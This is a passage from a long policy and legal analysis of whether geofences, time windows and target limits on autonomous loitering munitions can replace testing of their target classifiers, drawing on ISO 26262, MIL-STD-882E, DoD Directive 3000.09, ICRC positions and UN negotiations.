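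The appraisal must cover outside events that could disable two supposedly independent systems at once. The CAA's examples are hail, ice, snow, bird strikes, lightning and strong electromagnetic fields. An army would also have to consider an enemy trying to cause such a failure, and an estimate based on peacetime flying is of little use for predicting how often the enemy will succeed.

The default buffer would also be too narrow for the munition. Its width equals the drone's maximum height, which is 300 metres here, but the munition travels about 310 metres horizontally as it falls, before adding wind, delay or the warhead's danger radius. The CAA warns that the default may be too small for winged drones and can require a calculation of the fall or glide instead.

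SORA supports the containment argument, because regulators let people fly drones with little proof of reliability where few people are underneath and the surroundings are sparsely populated. But JARUS wrote SORA on the assumption that the main danger inside the flight area is a falling drone or a collision with another aircraft, not a drone that attacks what it finds there. To claim similar credit for an uncertified target classifier, an army would have to show that its engagement area contained almost nothing that the weapon could wrongly attack.

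### Dividing a requirement between two components

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, gives safety requirements a rating from A to D, with D the strictest. A component with no safety rating needs only ordinary quality management. The standard lets engineers divide a requirement between two components, each of which then gets a lower rating or none. A requirement with a D rating can be divided in three ways:

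- one component at C and the other at A;
- both components at B;
- one component at D and the other with no safety rating.

Each component must satisfy the original requirement on its own, and engineers must show that the two are independent enough that no plausible single cause defeats both. The division does not relax the target for random hardware failures. For a D rating, that target remains less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours for the whole system. If one component does the main job and the other is a safety mechanism guarding it, the standard recommends giving the higher rating to the safety mechanism, which is usually smaller and simpler.

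This is the reasoning behind the Simplex architecture, and it suits a geofence well. The monitor, with its own position source and its own way to end the flight, can keep the munition inside its area even if the flight software steers for the boundary. The monitor can therefore carry the full rating for this requirement, and the flight software needs none. If both use the same satellite signal, however, an enemy can mislead them together, and the engineers cannot claim this division of the rating.

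Inside the area, the munition must not attack an object that only looks like a target. Neither a geofence nor a clock can meet this requirement on its own, because neither distinguishes between objects. No second component shares the requirement, so the classifier keeps the full rating.

An independent check of the target could change this. For attacks on air-defence radars, a receiver that recognises their pulses might carry the full rating, so that the image classifier needs none. But engineers would then have to show that the receiver alone almost never accepts a look-alike, including a decoy transmitter, which is the kind of evidence they lacked for the classifier. Giving the receiver and the classifier a B rating each would reduce what engineers have to show for each, but only if the two make mistakes independently, which takes separate evidence to establish.

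ISO 26262 is also hard to apply to a classifier because it deals with malfunctions, such as a broken chip or a programming error. A neural network that labels a snowy tractor as a tank may be working as designed, so even full compliance with ISO 26262 would leave the classifier's main weakness untested. Carmakers have a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise when a system works as designed but is not good enough for the situation.

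ISO 26262 also relaxes its requirements when a dangerous situation is rare, much as a small or empty area reduces the number of look-alikes. If a failure would probably kill someone and the driver could do nothing to prevent it, the rating is D when the situation takes up more than 10 percent of driving time, C for 1 to 10 percent, B for less than 1 percent, and A when most drivers meet it less than once a year. The component still has a safety rating even at the lowest of these frequencies, whereas in the earlier calculation a sufficiently empty area allowed the classifier to attack everything it saw.

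### Military software

The Pentagon's standard for system safety, MIL-STD-882E, dates from 2012, with an amendment in 2023. Engineers can estimate how often a bolt will break from the history of similar bolts, but they have no such history for a new piece of software. The standard therefore sorts software by how much control it has and how bad the worst result could be. Together these determine a criticality index from 1 to 5, with 1 the most demanding:

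| Control category | Index if someone could die | Index if the worst result is severe injury |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Nothing can detect an error and intervene in time | 1 | 1 |
| 2: An independent safety mechanism has time to detect an error and intervene | 1 | 2 |
| 3: A person or another system must complete the command, and redundant, independent mechanisms guard against each hazard | 2 | 3 |

Index 1 requires safety engineers to analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and to test it in depth. Index 2 leaves out the code analysis, and index 3 also leaves out the design analysis.

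Under the military standard, a geofence with a working termination system can move the flight software from category 1 to category 2. But if an escaped munition could kill someone, the index stays at 1 and the amount of work stays the same. Under ISO 26262, the flight software would need no safety rating in this situation. The military standard therefore gives less credit for an independent monitor than ISO 26262 does.

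Inside the area, the classifier is in category 1 because no independent mechanism can recognise that the "tank" is a tractor. In the earlier example, the dive lasts 8.5 seconds and an operator's order has to begin at least 3.3 seconds before impact, so the operator has about five seconds to spot the mistake. That might justify category 2, but only if the operator could reliably see what the object was, and the index would still be 1. Category 3 would require a person or another system to complete every attack command, and if a person did so, the weapon would no longer be autonomous.

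Index 1 is also a poor fit for a neural network, because the network's mistakes come from its learned weights, not its code. A team could complete all the code analysis and still not know how often the network mislabels tractors.

The standard allows an army to go ahead without completing the work. If a programme leaves the work for index 1 incomplete, it must record the software's contribution to the overall risk as high. The programme manager must then either pay for the work or prepare a formal assessment so that someone can accept a high risk. Under Pentagon rules, that person is the service's acquisition executive, who ranks far above the programme manager. The executive might decide that a commander's limits make the risk worth taking, but those limits don't lower the classifier's index.

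MIL-STD-882E also ranks ways to reduce a risk. Designing out the hazard comes first, followed by engineered safety devices, warnings, and finally procedures and training. A geofence built into the weapon is an engineered device, while a boundary drawn on the commander's map is a procedure. The standard advises against relying on procedures alone when a mistake could kill, so an army should get more credit for limits that the weapon itself enforces.

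### Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and 2023

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets policy on autonomous weapons. The 2012 version required testing, training and doctrine to ensure that a weapon would work as expected against an adaptive enemy, complete its attacks within the time its commander intended, and be robust enough to minimise dangerous failures. The 2023 version kept this structure but added limits on geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" alongside the time limit.

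| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| What testing and training must achieve | "Ensure" that the weapon meets the requirements | Give "sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Risk to objects that are not targets | No separate item in the senior review | Senior officials check that the design and planned use account for it |
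| Lost radio link | A semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform must not select new targets | No explicit rule |
| Waiver for urgent need | Could not cover the legal review | No such exception in the waiver clause |

Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, concludes from the new wording that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons "that are unbounded in time and geography" (*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, 2023). However, the directive sets no maximum area or duration. It requires only that both match the intentions of the commander and operator. A munition that the commander intends to search 500 square kilometres for six hours can meet this requirement and still encounter hundreds of look-alikes.

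The limits do not replace evidence about the classifier. A weapon has to stay within them, work as expected and be sufficiently robust, so a weapon with an excellent geofence and an untested classifier does not meet the policy. The directive's separate section on testing applies however the military buys the weapon. Testers must verify that any AI in the weapon meets its design requirements for robustness. After software changes, they must check that critical safety features still work.

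The directive requires senior officials to verify, before development begins, that the planned tests will meet a standard "consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement". A programme could argue that a small, empty area makes serious consequences less likely and so justifies fewer tests, but the directive does not state how many fewer. It assigns an under secretary to oversee minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, which Scharre expects to help determine how safe an autonomous weapon needs to be.

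A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, targets, operating environment or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those of the approved version. An approval based on tests in an empty desert therefore may not cover a version for farmland, where the classifier would have to sort a different mix of objects.

The 2023 version weakens the policy's support for abort logic by omitting the rule on lost links. The 2012 version prohibited a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform from choosing a new target when its communications failed. Under the 2023 version, a weapon that can do this would probably count as autonomous and need review by senior officials, who could approve it.

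### Limits that earn a simpler approval

The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Some weapons with limits on place, target class and supervision can skip this review. For example, an operator-supervised weapon can skip it if it defends a crewed base, ship or vehicle against urgent or mass attacks and targets only equipment, not people. Weapons that skip the review must still meet the testing requirements.

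A Phalanx gun defending a ship against missiles fits this description, as does a Patriot battery defending itself against anti-radiation missiles. Human supervision and a restriction to missile targets can justify a simpler approval process for a defensive weapon, but a Patriot battery defending itself in this way, with both safeguards, still shot down the Tornado.

The 2023 version of the directive widened the exemption. Supervised weapons that defend a base no longer have to be there to qualify, and those defending uncrewed vehicles are now exempt too. Scharre points out that for uncrewed vehicles, the directive omits the requirement that the weapon be responding to an urgent or mass attack. This removes a limit on when the weapon may be used, without any evidence that its classifier has become more reliable.

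The directive gives even more weight to a procedural limit on some homing missiles. Suppose an operator selects a ship and fires a missile that turns on its seeker near the end of its flight. The missile counts as semi-autonomous, and so needs no senior review, if the operator relies on tactics and procedures to "maximize the probability" that the seeker will detect only the selected ship. The directive sets no minimum for that probability.

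The practice Harpoon that hit the Jagvivek in 1988 seems to fit this definition, although the accident long predates the directive. The crew had chosen a particular target, and the Navy relied on procedures to clear the area. The classification is based on the intention to keep other ships away from the seeker and is not evidence that the procedures work.

A munition set to attack any tank in a defined area doesn't qualify for this exemption. Under the 2023 version, a type of target, such as a particular model of tank, is not a "specific target group", so an operator has to choose a particular formation. Limits on area and target class therefore don't make an autonomous munition semi-autonomous, and it still needs senior review.

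### Criticism, waivers and revision

Human Rights Watch welcomed the added limit on area but criticised much of the rest of the 2023 version. It considers "sufficient confidence" weaker than "ensure", as does Scharre. In one respect the change matters less than it seems to, because testing could never ensure that a learned classifier would make no mistakes. But the policy gives no figure for "sufficient", so two officials could reach opposite decisions from the same 300 error-free trials.

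Human Rights Watch also worries that the new definition of an "unintended engagement" covers attacks on the wrong target but not all the harm that an attack on the right one might cause. A Pentagon official told civil society groups that the change was meant to broaden the definition. The definition still includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage, so an attack like the one planned on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia could count as an unintended engagement if it caused such damage. The change therefore seems likely to matter less in practice than the criticism suggests.

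The more serious criticism is that outsiders can't tell whether the review works. According to Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that the directive had not yet required any weapon to undergo the senior review. When the group asked again in 2023, an official would not discuss individual weapons. No public record shows officials rejecting a classifier for lack of evidence, or accepting limits in place of that evidence.

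In urgent cases, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review. Scharre calls this an escape clause. The 2012 text listed three officials who "may request" a waiver, joined by "and". The 2023 text lists four, joined by "or", so apparently any one of them can request it alone.

The waiver covers only the senior review and its checklist. The general policy on limits and testing, the section on testing and the separate duty to conduct a legal review still apply. Under the rules, a weapon with a waiver must therefore still have limits on time and area, and testers must still examine its AI, but the officials who would have checked this before fielding no longer have to. An army may be most tempted to offer limits in place of tests when a case is urgent, and the waiver means that the officials best placed to refuse need not review the weapon.

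The directive may also have changed since. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum on national security, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, by 3 September. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the memorandum also requires annual reviews and reverses several earlier oversight requirements. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the memorandum puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time.

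The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions needed only an update. Anyone relying on the 2023 provisions should check whether a newer version has replaced them.

In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire and harm to civilians if it shortened testing. He also suggested that an enemy might cause an accident with a hastily fielded weapon to get the host country to restrict US forces. Limits on area and time would only partly protect against this, because an enemy could place decoys inside the area or interfere with navigation near its edge. A yearly review could help if officials used it to collect evidence from the field, but they could also use it to remove requirements.

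### What a safety case could claim

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. For a contained weapon, it could start with a maximum acceptable rate of wrong attacks. Suppose an army sets that rate at one in 1,000 sorties and counts every escape from the area as a wrong attack. One escape in 100,000 sorties would use 1 percent of the allowance. If false satellite positions raised the escape rate to one in 1,000, escapes would use all of it, leaving no allowance for classifier errors.

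The case could then claim something different for each limit:

| Limit | What the safety case could claim | What evidence it would still owe |
|---|---|---|
| Area, enforced by a geofence | Flight software without proof of its own will not take the weapon out of the area | Proof or thorough testing of the monitor, measurements of the buffer, correct boundaries, and independence under jamming and false signals |
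| Area, chosen for its few look-alikes | The classifier may have a higher error rate | Surveys of comparable areas at comparable hours, and classifier tests on the objects found there |
| Time window | The weapon will stop searching on time, and fewer look-alikes will arrive | Tests of the clock and of the mechanism that ends the flight, and traffic counts for the hour of the attack |
| Target class, as a list of permitted labels | The weapon will ignore objects that the classifier assigns to other classes | The classifier's error rate on look-alikes, in full |
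| Target class, with an independent physical check | The classifier's error rate may be higher, because the check will reject some mistakes | Tests of the check on look-alikes that have already fooled the classifier |
| Abort logic | The weapon will stop when a specified trigger occurs | Reliability of the abort mechanism, and the share of wrong attacks in which a trigger occurs in time |

The first row is the only one in which a limit could replace nearly all the evidence about a complex component. That component is the flight software, and MIL-STD-882E would still call for the work on it. A certified geofence does not reduce the evidence needed for the classifier, so it does not justify an army's decision to skip testing the classifier.

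The classifier can gain most from the second row. In the earlier calculation, reducing the expected look-alikes from 25 per sortie to 0.25 cut the error-free trials required from 75,000 to 750. None of the rules discussed here sets how many trials such a reduction can replace for weapons, so the army would have to justify the number to whoever approves the safety case. The calculation also allocates the whole budget to the classifier. If escapes use 1 percent of it, the number of trials rises only to about 758, but if they use half, it doubles to 1,500.

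Some of the evidence also goes out of date faster than the rest. If engineers replace the neural network but leave the monitor alone, the proof of the geofence remains valid because it never depended on the network. They have to repeat the 750 trials for each new network, so a team that updates its classifier every week would have to repeat them every week. The army has to repeat the surveys for each new engagement area, even if the software has not changed.

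## Are such limits enough to make an attack lawful?

An attack can be unlawful even if the weapon has every approval its government requires, because the law of war applies to each attack as well as to the weapon. The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it, but the ICRC considers the rules below customary law, which binds every country.

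| Rule | What the attacker has to do | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects | 48, 51 and 52 |
| Ban on indiscriminate attacks | Direct every attack at a specific military objective, with a weapon that the attacker can aim at one and whose effects the attacker can limit as the law requires | 51(4) |
| Proportionality | Hold back if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage | 51(5)(b) and 57 |
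| Precautions | Do everything feasible to check the target and reduce harm to civilians, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful | 57 |

An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank normally qualifies by its nature. Other objects qualify only because of their location, purpose or use. For example, a farmer's lorry may become a military objective while it carries enemy soldiers to the front and stop being one afterwards.

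### Judging every possible attack in advance

Someone who fires a laser-guided missile at a tank has chosen that tank and can usually see what is next to it. Someone who launches a loitering munition into a box does not know which tank it will attack, or exactly where or when. The argument that such an attack can still be lawful runs as follows:

1. The law judges commanders on what they could reasonably know and expect when they decided to attack.
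2. The limits determine where, when and against what kind of object the munition may attack.
3. The commander knows what will be in the area during that time.
4. The commander can therefore estimate what the munition will hit and who will be nearby.
5. The commander can therefore judge before launch whether the attack is lawful.

The ICRC considers such limits necessary, but that does not make them sufficient. In its view, each strike by an autonomous weapon is an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, so commanders must judge by then whether it is lawful. Their judgment has to cover every strike that could happen in the area during the period, and allow for foreseeable changes. The ICRC says that commanders can do this only if strict constraints reduce the number of possible outcomes.

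### Does the estimate need the classifier's error rate?

A commander can sometimes make the estimate without knowing the classifier's error rate. If a stretch of desert contains only enemy tanks, even a weapon whose classifier labels everything as a tank will attack only tanks. The estimate then depends entirely on knowing what is in the area.

Suppose instead that the box contains one tank and four tractors, each with a driver. The munition can attack once, meets the five vehicles in random order and always recognises the tank. If it mistakes 1 percent of tractors for tanks, the chance that it attacks a tractor is about 2 percent. That chance rises to 18 percent if it mistakes 10 percent of tractors for tanks, and to 80 percent if it simply attacks the first vehicle it meets. A commander who does not know the error rate cannot tell how likely the munition is to attack a tractor.

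In a similar example, the ICRC says that activating a weapon against troop carriers would be an indiscriminate attack if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes. Activating the weapon without knowing what other objects could trigger a strike would also be indiscriminate, it says.

The law sets no maximum error rate, and a mistake is not automatically a violation. A commander who attacks a tractor may have acted lawfully if, after making every feasible check, they reasonably believed it was a tank. But without evidence of how often a classifier is wrong, a commander will struggle to form a reasonable belief about what it will attack.

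Taken literally, the ICRC's demand that "any and all possible strikes" comply would rule out every weapon that ever makes a mistake. Elsewhere in the same paper, it asks only that users can predict the effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty" and understand the risk of error. An army with an uncertified classifier cannot meet even this lower standard unless the area contains almost nothing that could confuse the classifier.

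Tractors in a field remain civilian objects even if a commander treats the whole box as the target. An area of land can itself be a military objective, for example a hill that controls a road, but Article 51(5)(a) forbids an attacker to bombard separate military objectives in a town or village as though they were a single one.

### Harm around a correct target

Even a perfect classifier would not be enough to show whether an attack is proportionate, because the harm depends on where the target is. Suppose a tank is equally likely to be in any of ten places in the permitted area. Nine are open fields, and the tenth is beside a farmhouse with six people inside. If an attack there would kill all six, the expected harm is 0.6 deaths, but the worst case is six.

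On the ICRC's approach, the commander has to judge the strike beside the farmhouse on its own. If six civilian deaths would be excessive for one tank, the commander may not launch the munition while that strike remains possible, even if the average looks acceptable. A geofence can rule out the strike. For a warhead that is dangerous within 100 metres and a position error of 10 metres, the forbidden zone would extend 110 metres from the farmhouse. It would not protect a bus that stops beside the tank, because the bus is not on the map.

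The military value of destroying a tank also varies. Ten countries, including the United Kingdom, France and Germany, have declared that military advantage should be assessed for an attack as a whole, not for isolated parts of it. The ICRC accepts this for related strikes, such as a salvo against the radars of one air-defence system, but says that even a combined attack must have defined limits. Fifty munitions that each search for an unrelated vehicle would need fifty separate assessments, even if they were launched in one salvo.

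Because so much depends on the situation, the UN's disarmament research institute has published a collection of combat scenarios for testing whether autonomous weapons could comply with the law. *Navigating International Humanitarian Law in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* (Puscas, 2026) describes the collection as a reference tool for states.

### How long does knowledge of the area stay valid?

Take the earlier box of 4 square kilometres with a road that brings in six vehicles an hour. A reconnaissance drone finds the box empty of civilian vehicles. If arrivals are random, the chance that none has entered after time t is

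P(no arrival) = e^(−φt)

where φ is the arrival rate. The chance is 95 percent after about 31 seconds and 37 percent after ten minutes. A munition that needs 200 seconds to search the box once, and starts at the moment of the reconnaissance, has a 28 percent chance that at least one vehicle will arrive before it finishes.

The commander has to account for these vehicles, because traffic on a known road is a foreseeable change. The commander can close the road, leave it out of the box or count the traffic in the estimate. If the traffic is counted, the box is no longer empty, so the estimate needs the classifier's error rate after all.

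Knowledge of what a target is doing can go out of date even faster. A lorry carrying soldiers may drop them off while the munition is on its way, and attacking it could then be unlawful. The ICRC therefore wants to limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, because their contribution to the fighting varies less. Even a tank's status can change, for example if its crew abandons it.

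### Who notices that the attack should stop?

Nobody may attack a person who is surrendering, unconscious or too badly wounded to resist. Article 57(2)(b) also requires an attacker to call off or pause an attack once it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a lawful one or that civilians would suffer excessive harm. But this can become apparent only if somebody is watching or the weapon can detect it.

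Recognising surrender is particularly hard to automate, partly because soldiers have no single agreed way to signal it. According to the ICRC's paper, Belgium, Cameroon and France, among others, regard a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada, Côte d'Ivoire and the United States take it to mean a wish to negotiate. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle may also look much like one about to raise it. Engineers training a second classifier for surrender would have trouble agreeing on the correct labels.

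The ICRC warns that using weapons that cannot recognise surrender to attack soldiers in large numbers may amount to denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. Its proposed ban on weapons that target people would remove many such cases. The ban would not protect a tank crew trying to surrender, because the munition's target is the tank.

An army might reply that it can't recall an artillery shell either, and that the law requires only feasible precautions. Feasible means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. If the enemy jams every radio link, live supervision may not be possible.

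The ICRC says that instructions given before an attack are not sufficient precautions by themselves, because the duty to call off the attack continues after launch. This applies to containment limits, which are instructions of that kind. The ICRC also says that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse a commander from precautions that another available weapon would have allowed. If a piloted drone with a fibre-optic cable could do the same job under jamming, the commander may have to use it.

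### What the ICRC and its study with SIPRI propose

The ICRC has called for new binding rules since 2021. It restated its position in October 2025 and published an updated version that December. It would ban weapons that target people and weapons that are unpredictable, and it names weapons that incorporate machine learning among the likely examples of the second group. The limits it proposes would apply only to weapons that neither ban covers, so a weapon with an uncertified classifier would probably be banned regardless of its geofence.

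Some of the ICRC's reasoning applies mainly to software that keeps learning after launch. A classifier with frozen weights will give the same answer to the same image every time, but users cannot infer from this how it will classify an image nobody has tested. Freezing the weights therefore makes the classifier repeatable without making it predictable in the ICRC's sense.

Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, are more favourable to containment. They suggest that the right controls can reduce unpredictability or at least compensate for it. They divide the controls into three groups:

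- Controls on the weapon restrict its targets, area, time and effects, and provide ways to deactivate it.
- Controls on the environment keep civilians out, for example with barriers, warnings or an exclusion zone.
- Controls through human supervision let a person watch the weapon and intervene.

The distinction shows a gap in the containment argument. A geofence limits where the munition can strike but does not keep tractors out of that area, and neither a geofence nor an exclusion zone can detect a surrender. Boulanin and colleagues recommend combining the groups of controls, but an army that sends a munition deep into enemy territory without a radio link can often use only controls on the weapon.

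Even for a desert containing only tanks, the ICRC would say that a weapon must be capable of lawful use in all its normal or expected circumstances, not just in one favourable place. An army could answer that it defines normal use as use in empty areas. A legal reviewer would then have to judge whether soldiers will keep to this definition in a desperate battle. The RAF restricted Brimstone's search mode when the ground became crowded, but Ukraine's ban on full autonomy, if it already applied, was apparently set aside for the test near Bakhmut.

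### The case that existing law is enough

Al-Monitor (2026) reports that Russia and the United States are among the countries that oppose new binding rules, arguing that existing law suffices. A state can hold this position and still support limits. In 2023 the United States and several allies submitted draft articles to the UN talks that listed restrictions on target types, duration, area and scale as ways of complying with existing law. These states also proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully.

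The reasoning is that the law places duties on people. The commander must use the munition lawfully, but the munition doesn't have to understand what a civilian is, any more than a rifle does. If the commander cannot estimate what the munition will hit, the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks forbids the launch. A new treaty would then add little for armies that obey the law and nothing for those that do not.

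The United States also argued in a 2018 working paper on humanitarian benefits that autonomy can reduce harm to civilians, for instance through more accurate attacks and weapons that deactivate themselves. The argument has some force when the realistic alternative is an artillery barrage, because a munition that searches for tanks may kill fewer civilians. The duty to choose the less harmful weapon could then favour the munition, but the same duty may rule it out if the alternative is a remotely piloted drone. In both cases the commander has to compare the expected harm, and so needs some idea of the classifier's error rate.

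The main weakness of relying on existing law is that governments disagree about what it requires of autonomous weapons, as the ICRC points out. Each government also reviews its own weapons, usually in secret. US Directive 3000.09 requires limits and testing but gives no figure for either. Two armies could therefore both claim to follow the law while demanding very different evidence about the same classifier.

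### The draft rules at the UN

States have discussed possible rules in a Group of Governmental Experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The most detailed wording on containment limits is in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December 2025. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.) It differs from the ICRC's proposals in several ways:

| Subject | ICRC | December 2025 draft |
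|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable weapons | Ban them | Prohibit their use if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances |
| Weapons that target people | Ban them | No explicit ban |
| Target types | Only objects that are military by nature | "Military objects" |
| Duration, area and number of attacks | Binding limits | States "should" limit or otherwise restrict them |
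| Civilians in the area | Use the weapon only where there are none | Use it within a defined perimeter, to minimise the likelihood of harm |
| Stopping the weapon | Human supervision and deactivation, with self-destruction or self-neutralisation where this is not feasible | Timely deactivation "and/or" self-destruction or a similar mechanism |

The phrase "anticipated and limited" matters most for an uncertified classifier. A geofence and a single-use warhead limit the effects, but the user also has to anticipate them. An army could argue from the words "in the circumstances of their use" that it can anticipate the effects in an empty desert, whatever the classifier's error rate. Under the draft, limits would not replace testing, because states should separately test and evaluate the weapons, including in realistic simulations.

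The "and/or" means that a drone with no radio link, which nobody can call off, could comply by destroying itself when its time runs out. The draft gives no maximum failure rate for the self-destruct mechanism. Another clause says that the weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through real-time learning. That would stop a munition from loosening its own limits, but an engineer could still load a new classifier every week.

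The rules would still apply to a weapon with limits. The draft states that a weapon can count as autonomous even when a human operator sets the parameters of its targets.

On 4 September 2026 the experts adopted by consensus a final report that replaced this draft. The legal scholar Aurel Sari writes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the report no longer requires a weapon's components to be "functionally integrated", only to operate together. He warns that a sensor elsewhere in a military network might therefore count as part of an autonomous weapon and need a legal review. If he is right, a reconnaissance drone that finds targets for a contained munition could need a legal review too.

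The December wording of the limits is therefore evidence of what states were prepared to discuss, not the final text. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final report did not fully reflect the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. In a paper for the final session, the ICRC (2026) praised the set of elements in the draft report but said that a binding treaty would need several other critical ones.

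A conference of the convention's 128 member states in Geneva had to decide what to do with the report. It ended in November 2026 without a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia. The states agreed that experts should spend two years drawing up rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), but left open whether the rules would be binding. For now, no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons sets a maximum area, duration or error rate for them.

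### The people inside the box

A smaller engagement area endangers fewer people, but it can increase the danger to each person still inside, because the munition is less likely to have attacked something else before reaching them. In the earlier example based on Kish and colleagues' model, a munition that searched the whole area met 25 look-alikes on average and attacked one of them 32 percent of the time, a risk of about 1.3 percent for each. When the planner confined the search to a tenth of the area and the target was still inside, the total risk fell to 4 percent. But the smaller area held an average of only 2.5 look-alikes, so the risk to each rose to about 1.6 percent.

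The most serious objection to containment is that the army chooses not to establish the classifier's error rate, while the people in the permitted area bear the consequences. They have not agreed to this and probably don't know that the area has been designated. They also keep their legal protection, since a farmer does not become a lawful target when a commander includes the farm in the area. Choosing the area carefully answers the objection only if nobody is there, and the Zaporizhzhia strike shows that an army may choose an area because of something located in a civilian place.

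Defenders of such weapons can reply that war has always carried this kind of risk. Artillery barrages endanger anyone near the target, as minefields do anyone who walks into them, and the law has never required weapons to be free of error.

The comparison with artillery has two weaknesses. Gunners know from test firings how widely their shells scatter around the aim point, so a commander can estimate the danger to a house 200 metres away, but nobody has the equivalent figure for an uncertified classifier. The classifier may also mistake anything in the permitted area that resembles a tank for a target, even a lone tractor, whereas shells land around a point that a person has chosen.

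Mines are a closer match, and the ICRC calls them rudimentary autonomous weapons. They attack whatever sets off a crude sensor within a fixed area, and some have a time limit. States first tried to contain them with a protocol in 1980 and a stricter one in 1996 that provided for fencing, monitoring and limits on how long some mines stay active. In 1997 most states decided this was not enough for anti-personnel mines and banned them.

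The reply is partly right, because the law permits some weapons that cannot tell a tractor from a tank, including anti-vehicle mines. But it also requires whoever lays the mines to take feasible precautions, such as fences, warning signs and monitoring. An army can rarely put up fences or signs around an area behind enemy lines, so it would have to rely on monitoring. If the monitoring detects a farmer, a munition without a radio link cannot receive an order to stop.
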